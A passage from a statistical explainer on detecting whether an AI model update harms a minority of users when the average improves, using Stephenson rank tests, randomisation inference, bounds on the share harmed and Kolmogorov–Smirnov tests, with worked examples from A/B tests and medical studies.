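However, breaking ties at random can make the result depend on luck. In the 40-user example, suppose the old-system user with 51 points had scored 43, the same as one of the five low scorers on the new system. These two users would share ranks 36 and 37. With s = 20, the p-value is 0.066 if the old-system user gets the worse rank and 0.037 if the new-system user does, so the random tie-break would decide whether the result was significant at the 5% level. Fixing the random seed in advance at least prevents the analyst from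 trying new seeds until the result looks better.

Another option is to give tied users the average of their weights. In this example, the two users would each get the average of the weights for ranks 36 and 37, and the test would give a single p-value of 0.0505. Caughey and colleagues show that this version of the statistic still increases when new scores rise relative to old ones, under the ordering their paper uses, which is enough for a valid randomisation test. But it is no longer distribution-free, so software must recalculate the range of chance results for each data set.

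Neither approach helps when answers are simply right or wrong, because all the failures are tied and none is more extreme than another. With averaged weights, the statistic depends only on how many failures the new system has, so the test reduces to Fisher's exact test for every s. Ordering the ties at random would only add noise. A Stephenson test therefore needs graded scores, such as quality ratings or success rates over many runs. Most studies of model updates count negative flips, which are based on right-or-wrong answers.

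### Where the statistic came from

W. Robert Stephenson introduced tests based on subsets of a single sample in 1981, in *A general class of one-sample nonparametric test statistics based on subsamples*. In *Two sample nonparametric tests based on subsamples*, Stephenson and Ghosh (1985) extended the idea to a family of tests for comparing two groups, which includes the Wilcoxon test.

The other line of work began with drug trials. In 1986, David Salsburg argued that many drugs have a large effect on a few patients and none on the rest, and that standard methods often miss such effects because they concentrate on the typical patient. In a version of his model for harm from an AI update, a fraction 1 − λ of the new system's users get scores from the same distribution as under the old system, and each remaining user gets the worst of ν independent scores from that distribution.

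In 1988, William Conover and Salsburg worked out which rank test has the most power under this model when λ is close to zero. Let u be the fraction of old-system scores that are better than a given score. An affected user is ν × u^(ν − 1) times as likely as an unaffected one to get that score. With ν = 5, this ratio is 5 for the worst scores and 0.31 at the median. A test for a small affected group should therefore weight each user roughly in proportion to u^(ν − 1). In a large experiment, u is close to r/N and C(r − 1, s − 1) is nearly proportional to (r/N)^(s − 1), so the Stephenson weights with s = ν are close to ideal. For ν = 2 they are the Wilcoxon weights, which Erich Lehmann had already studied under the same model in 1953.

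Conover and Salsburg's result covers only tiny values of λ and one pattern of harm. It doesn't guarantee that a Stephenson test will do better when 20% of users are affected, or when their scores fall in some other way. It also doesn't provide ν, which an analyst wouldn't know in practice, though Conover and Salsburg's calculations favoured subset sizes of about 5 or 6.

Paul Rosenbaum combined the two lines of work in *Confidence Intervals for Uncommon but Dramatic Responses to Treatment* (2007). Conover and Salsburg's weights were good at detecting rare large effects but did not measure their size. Rosenbaum could make confidence statements about the size of the effects by using Stephenson's weights, which are very similar and can be interpreted simply as counts of subsets. The paper's examples are the birth weights of babies whose mothers smoked during pregnancy, with each smoker matched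 to six other women, and DNA damage among workers at aluminium plants. Kim and colleagues note that Rosenbaum and Jeffrey Silber also used these tests in 2008 to detect "aberrant", or extreme, effects.

The results in Rosenbaum's later book are mixed for A/B testing. For 25 aluminium workers, each matched with a similar person who did other work, the p-value was 0.0076 with a subset size of 2 and 0.0078 with a subset size of 5. In the cancer study, every subset size from 2 to 20 gave a p-value of about one in a million or less. The larger subset sizes therefore made no practical difference when exposure was treated as random within each pair.

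Larger subsets helped when Rosenbaum allowed for hidden differences between the matched people. If such differences could make one woman's odds of seeing a medical oncologist up to 1.5 times those of her match, the p-value in the cancer study could be as high as 0.051 with a subset size of 2, but no higher than 0.0002 with a subset size of 20. Random assignment removes this kind of bias from an A/B test, so these two examples are weak evidence that a Stephenson test would outperform the Wilcoxon test there. The common and rare effects also pointed in the same direction in both examples, unlike those of an update that helps most users and harms a few.

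Caughey and colleagues stated explicitly in 2017 that a Stephenson test can detect an effect on some units even when the average effect has the opposite sign. Later applications have been in the usual subjects of causal inference, and none appears to involve AI evaluation. For example, *Detecting Where Effects Occur by Testing Hypotheses in Order* (2026) analyses trials of programmes for college students using a test that combines several Stephenson statistics.

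## What does a significant result prove?

In the example with 40 users, the Stephenson test with s = 20 gave a p-value of 0.0236, because all five of the worst scores belonged to users of the new system. That calculation assumed a sharp null, under which the update changed nobody's score. Rejecting this null shows only that the update changed at least one user's score, but the same p-value also supports the more useful conclusion that the update lowered at least one user's score.

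### The objection to the sharp null

Statisticians have long complained that the sharp null is too implausible to be worth testing. Jerzy Neyman called it "uninteresting and academic" in 1935, and Andrew Gelman argued in 2011 that it almost never makes sense to test for effects of exactly zero. The complaint applies well to AI updates, because even retraining a model with a different random seed changes some of its answers. No experiment is needed to show that a new version differs from the old one.

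A related complaint is about effect sizes. Researchers usually get a range of plausible effects from a randomisation test by testing a series of constant effects (everybody lost 1 point, everybody lost 2 points, and so on) and keeping the values that the test does not reject. If an update helps some users and harms others, every constant is wrong, and it is unclear what the remaining values describe.

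Caughey and colleagues mention several defences of testing the sharp null. Some researchers use the test as a first check on whether there is any effect to study, and others accept a constant effect as a convenient approximation. Caughey and colleagues themselves argue that many randomisation tests are valid without the sharp null. A test for harm is also valid for the bounded null, under which no user loses but each may gain any amount. Rejecting the bounded null means that at least one individual effect is negative, so the update was not what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

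### Why the test stays valid when some users gain

The proof requires a statistic that never falls when a new-system user's score gets worse or an old-system user's score gets better. Caughey and colleagues call such a statistic "effect increasing" (with the signs reversed). The Stephenson statistic has this property because, if a new-system user's score drops below an old-system user's, the two swap ranks and the new-system user gets the larger weight.

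Suppose that the update harmed nobody but helped some users, so that Y(1) is at least as high as Y(0) for everyone. The test recalculates the statistic for every other assignment that could have occurred. In doing so, it gives each user the score observed in the experiment, whichever system the user would have had. Some of those scores are wrong:

| System in the experiment | System in the other assignment | Correct score | Score the test uses | Error if nobody loses |
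|---|---|---|---|---|
| new | new | Y(1) | Y(1) | none |
| new | old | Y(0) | Y(1) | none or too high |
| old | new | Y(1) | Y(0) | none or too low |
| old | old | Y(0) | Y(0) | none |

For example, a user who would score 74 with the old system and 80 with the new one might get the old system in the experiment. In an assignment that gives this user the new system, the correct score is 80, but the test uses 74.

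New-system scores are sometimes too low and old-system scores sometimes too high. Both errors raise the values that the test compares with the observed statistic, which itself contains no errors, so the p-value is too large. The correct p-value would be 0.05 or less in at most 5% of experiments, so the same limit holds for the larger one.

The same argument works for any tolerated loss. To test whether anybody lost more than 3 points, an evaluator adds 3 points to every new-system score and repeats the test. The evaluator can use this to ignore losses too small to matter.

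The proof also applies to the difference in means and the Wilcoxon statistic, because both are effect increasing. A significant fall in the average therefore proves that at least one user lost. The tests differ in power, however. In the 40-user example, the mean and the Wilcoxon test give no evidence of harm. They give strong evidence of improvement and so, by the same proof, strong evidence that at least one user gained. This is compatible with the Stephenson result, since an update can help one user and harm another.

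The proof treats each user's two scores as fixed, but a language model's answers vary from run to run. If chance affects each user's score separately, the test is still valid for a slightly different null, that for every user and every score, the new system is at least as likely as the old one to score at least that high. More erratic answers violate this null even if the average stays the same. For example, a user who always scored 70 before the update and now scores 40 or 100 with equal probability has the same average, but the test could detect the new low scores.

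### The size of the largest loss

Testing a series of tolerated losses gives a lower bound on the largest loss. In the 40-user example, the five low scorers on the new system scored 40 to 44, and the worst old-system score was 51:

| Largest loss under the null | Low scores after adding it back | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 to 44 | 0.024 |
| 7.5 | 47.5 to 51.5 | 0.037 |
| 8.5 | 48.5 to 52.5 | 0.074 |
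| 9.5 | 49.5 to 53.5 | 0.156 |

If nobody had lost more than 7.5 points, at least four of the five would have scored below 51 with the old system too. Random assignment would rarely put so many of the lowest-scoring users in the new group. If losses could be as large as 8.5 points, only three of the five would certainly have scored below 51 with the old system, and chance could more easily explain that.

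The p-value is 0.037 for any loss between 7 and 8 points and exceeds 0.05 for larger losses. We can therefore be 95% confident that at least one user lost 8 points or more, and 90% confident that at least one lost 9 or more. A loss of exactly 8 points creates ties between old and new scores, but Su and Li prove in *Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies* that the order of tied users does not change the bound.

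A researcher who assumed that everybody lost the same amount would report these same limits. Without that assumption, the limits still hold for the largest loss, so one-sided intervals in older studies can often be reinterpreted this way.

### The number of users who lost

A small change to the test gives a lower bound on the number of users the update harmed. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the update harmed at most one user, by any amount. The analyst must then assume that this user accounts for as much of the evidence as possible, which means choosing the worst-scoring user on the new system and assuming an unlimited loss. This user would then have had the best score of all under the old system, so their badness rank changes from 40 to 1.

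The other four low scorers now hold the four worst ranks, and the p-value is C(36, 20) / C(40, 20) = 0.053. Allowing two users unlimited losses leaves three low scorers and gives 0.115. Allowing three gives 0.244.

The analyst can therefore claim only that at least one user lost at the 95% level, and that at least two did at the 90% level. The five bad scores don't support a larger claim at these levels because some users would do badly with any system, and random assignment puts the three worst of 40 users in a given group more than a tenth of the time.

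This step depends on ranks because they limit the influence of any one user. A single user with an unlimited loss would outweigh everyone else's scores in a difference in means, but in a rank test that user can at most move from the worst rank to the best. Ranks also make the calculation feasible. Because the statistic is distribution-free, the analyst only has to find the set of effects that makes it smallest, instead of running a new randomisation test for every possible set.

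We can combine the two calculations. If we allow one user an unlimited loss and assume nobody else lost more than 7.5 points, the p-value is 0.082. So with 90% confidence, the second-largest loss was at least 8 points.

### Why all these bounds hold at once

Making many claims from the same data usually requires a correction, because each claim adds another chance of error. Caughey and colleagues prove that these bounds need no such correction.

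The reason is that every possible error requires the same unlucky event. Let T* be the value the statistic would have if users in both groups had used the old system. The unlucky event is that T* exceeds the test's 5% threshold. Nobody can calculate T*, because the new group's old-system scores are missing, but random assignment guarantees that this event happens in at most 5% of experiments.

If a null such as "at most three users lost more than 4 points" is true, the users' actual effects are among the sets of effects it permits, and those actual effects give the value T*. The test uses the permitted set that gives the smallest statistic, so its statistic is at most T*. It can therefore reject a true null only if T* exceeds the threshold. In at least 95% of experiments T* does not exceed the threshold, and all the bounds are then correct simultaneously.

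In the 40-user example, the analyst can thus be 90% confident that one user lost at least 9 points and another lost at least 8. The guarantee covers only one value of s, which the analyst must choose in advance.

### An application to benzene exposure

Caughey and colleagues used the method to reanalyse a study of shoe workers exposed to benzene, a chemical that can damage chromosomes. The data covered 58 exposed workers and 20 unexposed people who lived nearby. The reanalysis paired the unexposed group with the 20 workers most similar in age, drinking and smoking, and then treated exposure among these 40 people as random. The outcome was the percentage of a person's cells with each type of chromosome damage. In each cell of the table, the p-value comes first, followed by the 90% lower bound on the largest harm in percentage points:

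| Type of damage | Difference in means | Wilcoxon | Stephenson (s = 10) | Fewest people harmed (90% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps | near 0; 11.3 | near 0; 11.1 | near 0; 14.2 | 15 of 40 |
| Breaks | 0.001; 2.0 | 0.013; 0.0 | 0.001; 5.9 | 6 of 40 |
| Rearrangements | 0.024; 0.7 | 0.239; 0.0 | 0.027; 4.3 | 2 of 40 |

For at least 9 of the 40 people, exposure would raise the share of cells with gaps by 5 points or more. The choice of statistic matters even when p-values agree. For rearrangements, the mean and Stephenson tests gave almost the same p-value, but the Stephenson bound on the largest harm was about six times as high as the mean test's bound.

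Unlike the treatment in an A/B test, benzene exposure in this study was not randomly assigned, so hidden differences between the groups could explain part of the result. Benzene also raised the average damage, so the study does not show the method detecting harm when the average improves.

### Less cautious bounds

The count of harmed users is cautious because the method assumes that all of them got the new system, while random assignment to equal groups should put only about half of them there. *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects* (Chen and Li, 2024) shows that the original bound applies to the new system's users alone. In the 40-user example, this means that at least 2 of the 20 new-system users were harmed, at the 90% level, which is 10% of that group rather than 5% of all users. By the same logic, benzene increased chromosome gaps in at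 least 15 of the 20 exposed workers.

Chen and Li give two ways to extend this result to everybody in the experiment. One is to run a second test that uses unusually good scores in the old-system group to infer how many of its members would have done worse with the new system. The analyst runs each test at the 95% level and adds the two counts to get a total with 90% confidence.

The other method uses only the new-system group but treats it as a random sample of everyone. Suppose that an update harmed at most m of N users. The number of them in the new group, H, then follows a hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. The analyst chooses a cut-off j and adds two probabilities:

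p = (p-value for "at most j new-system users lost") + P(H > j).

The second term covers the risk that random assignment put unusually many of the harmed users in the new group.

Chen and Li tried both methods on an experiment with 233 primary-school teachers, of whom 164 took a course on teaching electric circuits. Using the original method, they could say with 90% confidence that at least 37.8% of all the teachers gained. That lower bound was 52.4% when they tested both groups and 46.4% when they used the hypergeometric method.

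Testing both groups does not always improve the result. In the 40-user example, the old-system users have no unusually good scores, so the second test adds nothing, and the stricter level for each test reduces the count of harmed users from two to one. The count stays at two with the hypergeometric method. Chen and Li found a similar pattern when they tripled the spread of the trained teachers' scores without changing their mean. They could conclude that at least 70 teachers gained with the hypergeometric method, compared with at least 54 with the method that tests both groups. An update that helps most users and badly harms a few also spreads out the new system's scores, so the hypergeometric method may suit it better.

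### Experiments with separate groups

Su and Li extended the bounds to experiments that randomise separately within groups, such as languages. The test ranks users within each language and adds up the languages' statistics. To test whether at most ten users lost, the analyst must find the way of dividing ten losses of unlimited size among the languages that makes the total statistic smallest.

Choosing these users one at a time can miss the smallest total. In the 40-user example, removing the worst user lowers the Stephenson statistic by about 4 billion subsets, removing a second lowers it by 9 billion, and removing a third lowers it by 18 billion. It may therefore be best to remove several users from a language where removing the first lowers the statistic only a little. Su and Li show that this is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items into a limited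 space. Software can solve it exactly in time that grows with the square of the number of users. A faster method gives a p-value that may be slightly too large but is still valid.

Su and Li's method also covers studies without random assignment. Chen and Li used an improved version to compare each of 512 daily smokers with two similar non-smokers. They concluded with 90% confidence that smoking raised the level of cadmium, a toxic metal, in the blood of at least 30% of the smokers. That conclusion holds even if hidden differences made one person up to 2.2 times as likely to smoke as a matched person. The weaker claim that smoking raised the level in at least one smoker holds even if they made one person up to 38 times as likely to smoke.

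### What a rejection leaves open

A p-value of 0.0236 means that a harmless update would produce evidence this strong in at most 2.4% of experiments. It is not the probability that the update was harmless. A company that tested 1,000 harmless updates at the 5% level could get up to about 50 false alarms.

A rejection also doesn't show which users the new system harmed. Any of the five low scorers might have scored just as badly with the old system, and a user who scored 81 with the new system might have scored 95 with the old one. Finding a harmed group requires further tests on users' characteristics.

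A significant result also doesn't identify the cause of the loss. If the new model ran on an unreliable server during the experiment, its scores could look the same as if it were worse at Swahili than the old model. Random assignment shows that something about receiving the new system caused the loss, but not which part of the system was responsible.

A significant result also does not show whether a large average gain justifies a serious loss for a few people. That depends on what the scores measure and who bears the loss.

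The bounds describe the people in the experiment. Chen and Li extend them to a larger population if the participants are a random sample of it, but the bounds become less informative as the population grows. If at least one of 40 users sampled from a user base of a million lost, then at least one person in that user base lost, but the share of the user base that lost could be tiny.

### Why a non-significant result does not show safety

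A test can fail to reject the bounded null because nobody lost, or because it had too little power to detect the losses. In the 40-user example, the test detects the harm with s = 20 but misses it with s = 5. If only four users had scored badly and the fifth had scored above 80, the p-value with s = 20 would be 0.053, even if those four had received dangerous advice and scored zero.

A low count is no more reassuring, because "at least one user lost" is also true if half of them lost. Kim and colleagues show how much such counts depend on the test. In the teacher experiment, a single poorly chosen rank statistic could suggest that the course helped only a small minority of the teachers who took it. A test of the same scores that combined several statistics suggested that the course helped about half.

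Evidence of safety requires an upper limit on the number of users who lost, which can come from a lower limit on the number who gained. In the 40-user example, the new system has the 15 best scores. Applying the test with s = 20 in the other direction shows with 95% confidence that at least 11 users gained, so at most 29 lost. Together with the test for harm, this gives 90% confidence that the update harmed between 1 and 29 of the 40 users.

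## When can an A/B test reveal harm that the average hides?

In the 40-user example, the harmed users made up a quarter of the new system's group and had the five worst scores in the experiment. Detecting rarer harm requires a larger subset size and more users. Some harm doesn't show up in the scores of an A/B test, however many users take part.

### A simulation with 120 users

Caughey and colleagues simulated experiments with 120 units, half in each group, to compare several tests' power to detect individual gains when the average effect was zero or negative. The simulated scores and effects were symmetric, so the results apply equally to individual losses when the average effect is zero or positive.

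In those terms, the old scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each individual effect was the average effect plus normally distributed variation independent of the old score. The tests used a 10% significance level. When the average effect was zero or a gain, the difference in means and the Wilcoxon test had almost no power to detect that anyone was made worse off. Stephenson tests with larger subset sizes did detect these losses.

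The Stephenson tests can reveal harm here because uneven effects spread out the new scores. Suppose the average gain is 0.5 and the individual effects have a standard deviation of 2. About 40% of users do worse with the new system, but a new score is still higher than an old one in 58% of pairings, so the Wilcoxon test favours the new system. However, the worst score among ten random users comes from the new system about 69% of the time.

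Tests with very large subset sizes lost power when most effects pointed in the direction of the test and varied little. They were also sensitive to outliers. When Caughey and colleagues gave one unit the same extreme score under both treatments, 10 standard deviations from the mean, most of the tests had about the same power as before, but those with very large subset sizes lost much of theirs. Caughey and colleagues recommend s = 10 as a compromise.

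With the signs reversed, another of the paper's simulations describes an update that lowers the outcome by 2 points for 95% of users and raises it by 50 points for the other 5%, for an average effect of +0.6. Two thirds of the 120 users received the new system. In a typical run, the method for counting affected users would show with 90% confidence that at least 36 of them were worse off.

In both simulations, a large share of users lost. A localised regression is harder to detect because far fewer users provide evidence of harm.

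### How the subset size limits the detection of rare harm

Suppose a large A/B test gives each system to half of the users. A share h of the new system's users score below everyone else, and the rest score above every user of the old system. This is a hard case for a test of harm because the majority gain a lot.

A random user belongs to the harmed group with probability h/2, so a random subset of s users contains none of them with probability (1 − h/2)^s. The worst member of such a subset has the old system, unless the subset happens to contain no old-system users, which is very unlikely for the values of s considered here. The new system therefore has the worst score in about 1 − (1 − h/2)^s of all subsets. Chance alone would give one half, so the statistic points toward harm only if

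(1 − h/2)^s < 1/2.

This requires a subset size s of at least 14 if the update harms 10% of the new system's users, 28 if it harms 5% and 139 if it harms 1%. If h is the share of users harmed, s must exceed about 1.4/h. With a smaller s, a bigger experiment only strengthens the evidence that the new system is better. In this situation, a test with the recommended s = 10 points toward harm only if h is above about 13%.

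A subset size just above the minimum is not much use either. If the update has no effect, the share of subsets whose worst member has the new system averages one half, with a standard deviation of about

(s − 1) / (2 × √(N(2s − 1))),

where N is the number of users. A test at the 5% level rejects when the observed share is at least 1.645 standard deviations above one half. With h = 5% and s = 30, the expected share is only 53%, so even odds of rejection require about 9,300 users. With s = 60, the share is 78% and 250 users are enough.

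The large gains of the other 95% of users are the main obstacle. The table gives the number of users needed for even odds of rejection when 5% of the new system's users fall to the bottom, under three assumptions about everyone else:

| Subset size | Others rise above all old scores | Others gain 0.25 standard deviations | Others unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Wilcoxon) | never | never | 1,400 |
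| 10 | never | 3,600 | 280 |
| 30 | 9,300 | 240 | 140 |
| 60 | 250 | 160 | 130 |
| 100 | 190 | 170 | 160 |

If an update harms some users and leaves the others unchanged, the statistic points toward harm for every subset size. But the average effect is then negative too, so it doesn't hide the harm. Conover and Salsburg's preference for subset sizes of 5 or 6 is based on this case, so it is a poor guide for an update that improves most users' scores.

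The middle column is probably closer to a typical update. It assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the other 95% of users gain a quarter of a standard deviation. The average effect is positive as long as the harmed users lose less than 4.75 standard deviations on average, and new scores are higher than old ones in 54% of pairings. The mean and the Wilcoxon test can therefore both indicate an improvement, while a Stephenson test with s = 30 has a 50% chance of detecting the harm with 240 users. An analyst who doesn't know h can't read the right subset size from this table, which is partly why Kim and colleagues combine several rank statistics in one test.

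The smallest numbers in the table are rough, because the normal approximation works poorly with so few harmed users. An experiment with 190 users has 95 on the new system, and 5% of them is about five people. If the others rise above all old scores, an exact calculation with s = 100 gives a p-value of 0.03 when five users are at the bottom and more than 0.06 when four are, so the result depends on a single user.

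The calculations also assume that no old-system user does as badly as the harmed users. In practice, some users may get very low scores with any system. Suppose that 5% of old-system users and 10% of new-system users score in the same low range, in random order, while everyone else on the new system scores above the remaining old-system users. The update still adds 5 percentage points of very bad outcomes, but with s = 60 the test needs about 770 users instead of 250.

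### The smallest number of harmed users

A balanced test needs about five harmed users with the worst scores to get a p-value below 5%, however large the experiment. Suppose only four harmed users in the new group have the worst scores, and the rest of that group score above everyone in the other group. The p-value is then at least the probability that random assignment puts all four in the new group, as in the 40-user example. In a large balanced test, that probability is about (1/2)^4 = 6.25%. With five users, it is about (1/2)^5 = 3.1%.

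Four harmed users are enough on their own only in experiments with 30 users or fewer. Because users are drawn without replacement, all four are slightly less likely to fall in the new-system group by chance, and with 30 users the probability is just under 5%. In larger experiments, four may still be enough if other new-system users happen to have poor scores.

Five harmed users in the new group correspond to about ten people in the whole experiment whom the update would harm, because about half of them still have the old system. Giving the new system to fewer users lowers the number needed in the new group but not necessarily the total. If one user in ten receives it, the two worst scores both fall in the new group by chance only 1% of the time, so two harmed users can be enough. But the experiment must then include about 20 people whom the update would harm to have two of them in the new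 group on average.

### Harm that leaves no trace in the scores

A larger experiment can't reveal harm that doesn't change the two distributions of scores in a telling way. Suppose that half of all users score 40 with the old system and half score 90. The update might affect them in either of these ways:

| | Some users lose | Nobody loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from 40 to 90 | 30% | 20% |
| Fall from 90 to 40 | 10% | 0% |
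| Stay at 40 | 20% | 30% |
| Stay at 90 | 40% | 50% |
| Users with 40 under the new system | 30% | 30% |
| Users with 90 under the new system | 70% | 70% |

In both cases, half of the old system's group score 40 and half score 90. In the new system's group, 30% score 40 and 70% score 90, so the average rises from 65 to 75. One user in ten may have dropped from 90 to 40, but the share scoring 90 still grows because more users rose from 40 to 90.

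If the users are a random sample from a large population, any test based on these scores has the same probability of rejecting in both cases. A valid test at the 5% level rejects at most 5% of the time when nobody loses, so it also rejects at most 5% of the time when 10% of users lose.

More generally, an A/B test can show harm only if, for some cut-off, a larger share of users score below it with the new system than with the old one. If there is no such cut-off, users could fall in the same order under both systems, from lowest score to highest, and nobody would score lower with the new one. Finding any harm would then require both scores for the same user or prompt, as in a paired comparison.

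### Bounds on the share of users harmed

An A/B test usually can't show the exact share of users harmed, but the distributions of outcomes in its two groups limit what that share can be. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) derives the narrowest possible limits for outcomes that are either good or bad, such as whether a user renews a subscription.

A harmed user has a good outcome with the old system and a bad one with the new system. So the share of harmed users can't exceed either the old system's success rate or the new system's failure rate. It must also be at least as large as any fall in the success rate, because only harmed users can cause a fall. If the success rate rises or stays the same, this lower bound is zero. In Kallus's example, half of users click with each version of a website. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped half of all users from clicking while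 making the other half click.

An A/B test with only good and bad outcomes, such as whether a user gave a thumbs-up or completed a task, can never prove harm from the overall results if the average improves. This is true whatever statistical test the analyst uses.

Information about users can narrow the limits. An analyst applies the same reasoning to each type of user and then averages the results over all users:

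- lower bound: the average of max(0, old success rate − new success rate)
- upper bound: the average of min(old success rate, new failure rate)

Suppose that 90% of users write in English and 10% in Swahili:

| | English | Swahili | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Old success rate | 80% | 40% | 76% |
| New success rate | 90% | 20% | 83% |
| Limits on the share harmed | 0% to 10% | 20% to 40% | |

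Splitting the results by language narrows the range for the share of users who could be harmed from 0% to 17% down to 2% to 13%. The lower limit comes entirely from a fall of 20 percentage points among Swahili speakers, who make up 10% of users. Harm to 2% of all users can look negligible even when at least a fifth of Swahili speakers are worse off.

More detailed information narrows the bounds further, but they meet only if that information perfectly predicts each user's outcome under at least one of the systems. If a company gave each type of user whichever system had the higher success rate for that type, the lower bound would return to zero. Some users might still lose from the change, but no one could prove it from the data.

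These bounds assume that the analyst knows the success rates exactly. With real data, Kallus uses machine learning to estimate the rates for different kinds of user, and uses separate parts of the data to fit the predictions and to calculate the bounds. If the predictions are poor, the estimated bounds tend to be too wide but are still valid.

Kallus also gives bounds for graded scores. The lower bound is the share of new-system users who score below a cut-off minus the share of old-system users who do, taken at the cut-off where this difference is largest. In the 40-user example, a quarter of new-system users and no old-system users score below 50, so the lower bound is 25%. The other new-system users score above every old-system user, so the upper bound is also 25%. If the 40 users perfectly represented a large population, exactly a quarter of that population would be harmed.

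The earlier confidence limits for that example were much wider, from 1 to 29 of the 40 users, because they allow for chance in the assignment. A larger experiment would narrow them. In the example with scores of 40 and 90, however, the harmed share could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, no matter how many users were tested.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The largest gap between two cumulative distributions is also the statistic in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Simonsohn (2024), in *Off-Label Smirnov*, explains why it sets a minimum for the share of people affected. Suppose 72% of one group would pay 24 dollars for a bottle of red wine, and 42% of a separate group would pay that for white. At least 30% of people must then value the red more. When answers are graded rather than yes or no, the same argument works at every price, and the largest gap gives the highest minimum.

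The gaps in the two directions can reveal opposite effects in the same experiment. In one of Simonsohn's studies, people priced either a $50 gift certificate or a lottery that paid either a $50 or a $100 certificate. The gaps implied that at least 55% would pay more for the certificate and at least 18% would pay more for the lottery. Simonsohn suggests using the method for drugs such as antidepressants, which help most patients but make depression worse in a few.

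Simonsohn's percentages are estimates that don't account for sampling error. The largest of many gaps is usually above zero even when a treatment does nothing, so a small gap in the harmful direction is weak evidence of harm. The test's p-value accounts for the search over cut-offs.

Du and Li (2026), in *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects*, turn the one-sided version into a randomisation test of the bounded null and use it to obtain confidence bounds for all the effect quantiles. In large experiments and under some technical conditions, these bounds are at least as good as the best ones obtainable from the two score distributions alone.

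The method gives a simple lower bound on the share of users harmed. In a large balanced test with N users, the 95% threshold for the largest gap is about √(6/N), or 2.4 percentage points with 10,000 users. If the observed gap is 5 points, the analyst subtracts the threshold and concludes that the update harmed at least about 2.5% of the people who received it.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test doesn't require choosing a subset size, and large gains for other users can't cancel the gap at a low cut-off. It can also find harm in the middle of the range, which a Stephenson test with a large s can miss. For example, if some users fall from 80 to 60 but many others score below 50 with either system, the Stephenson test gives the harmed users almost no weight.

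However, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has much less power than a Stephenson test against rare, extreme harm. Suppose 5% of new-system users fall below everyone else. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then needs about 2,400 users for a 50% chance of rejection at the 5% level, because the gap it can detect with that probability is about √(6/N). A Stephenson test with s = 60 needs between 130 and 250 users, depending on what happens to everyone else. In the 40-user example, the exact p-value for harm is 0.29 with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and 0.0236 with the Stephenson test at s = 20.

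The two-sided test is not valid for the bounded null, because it can reject when everyone gains. Caughey and colleagues point out that a randomisation test using the t statistic isn't valid either. A single very large loss can increase the standard error proportionally more than the difference in means. As one new-system user's loss grows without limit, the t statistic approaches −1, even if it was −3 before.

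### Tests for varying effects

Another approach is to test whether the update affected everyone equally, using the randomisation test from *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (Ding, Feller and Miratrix, 2014). If every user gained the same amount, subtracting that amount from the new scores would make the two distributions match except for chance differences. The test measures the largest remaining gap between them.

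Nobody knows the true average effect, and subtracting an estimate of it before using the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold can produce far too many false rejections. In simulations with 1,000 units and strongly skewed scores, this method rejected a true hypothesis of constant effects 45% of the time at the 5% level. Ding and colleagues instead calculate a 99.9% confidence interval for the average effect and run a randomisation test for many values in it. They take the largest p-value and add 0.001 to cover the chance that the interval misses the true average.

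They applied the test to Head Start, a US preschool programme, using data from 3,586 children. The p-value for a constant effect on vocabulary scores was 0.033. It fell to 0.003 when they adjusted for the children's characteristics and allowed the effect to differ by age, language background and earlier academic skills. The programme's effect therefore varied in ways that those three characteristics did not explain. *Permutation Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* extends this approach to find which subgroups have varying effects.

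But effects can vary without any unit losing. In one of Ding and colleagues' simulations, the effect was 1 plus 0.2 times the unit's old score, and old scores had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A unit would lose only if its old score were more than 5 standard deviations below the mean, which almost never happens. With 800 units, the test still rejected a constant effect 52% of the time. It would also reject in a large experiment with scores of 40 and 90, whether or not any unit lost.

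The result also depends on the scale of the scores. A programme that adds the same number of dollars to everyone's earnings raises low earnings by a larger percentage, so its effect varies on a percentage scale. Ding and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if the new system's distribution is better at every point, stretching the scale can make the two distributions differ by a constant amount. Quality scores for AI answers rarely have a natural scale. But stretching a scale never turns a loss into a gain or changes the ranks, so a rank test of whether anybody lost gives the same result on every scale.

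### Users, conversations and messages

All these tests must use the same unit that the experiment randomized. If a company randomly assigns users to systems, 50 messages from one user are not 50 independent observations.

Suppose that 20 users receive each system and everyone sends 50 messages. One user in the new group asks unusually hard questions and would get the 50 worst answers in the experiment with either system. A test that treated each message as separately randomized would calculate a probability of less than one in a quadrillion that all 50 worst scores would land in the new group by chance. The actual probability is one half, because the experiment randomized users and all 50 messages went to whichever system that user was assigned.

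A randomisation test must reassign units the same way the experiment assigned them. The simplest way is to calculate one score per user and rank the users. An analyst can also rank individual messages but reassign whole users when calculating the p-value. According to Caughey and colleagues' results, this test is still valid for the bounded null. But users can send different numbers of messages, and scores from the same user cluster, so the statistic is no longer distribution-free and the simple method for counting harmed users no longer applies.

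The harms the test can find depend on how each user's answers are combined into a score. If one of a user's 50 answers falls from 90 to 0, the user's average falls by only 1.8 points. The share of answers below some minimum quality, or the user's worst answer, would reflect the failure better. However, people who send more messages are more likely to get at least one very bad answer, so the worst-answer score can change just because the new system changes how much people use it.

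Assigning individual messages at random would give more units, but a message's score might then depend on the assignments of earlier messages. The definition of an individual effect assumes that a unit's score depends only on its own assignment. For example, the new system might have to continue from a mistake that the old system made two messages earlier, so the comparison would mix the effects of both systems. Assigning whole conversations avoids this unless one conversation affects another, as when the system remembers earlier conversations or the user learns from them.

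Sometimes the right unit of analysis is larger than a user. If a company assigns the same system to everyone at a business customer, it has randomised customers, not employees. With three customers in each group, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, as in the six-user example, even if each customer has 10,000 employees.

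## What changes when both systems answer the same prompt?

A paired comparison shows how each prompt's score changes between the two systems, which an A/B test can't show because it gives only one score per user. If the scores contained no noise, every change would be an individual effect, and a single drop would prove harm without a statistical test.

In practice, the model and the grader both add noise, so the evaluator has to find out whether the falls are more than chance.

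### Sources of noise

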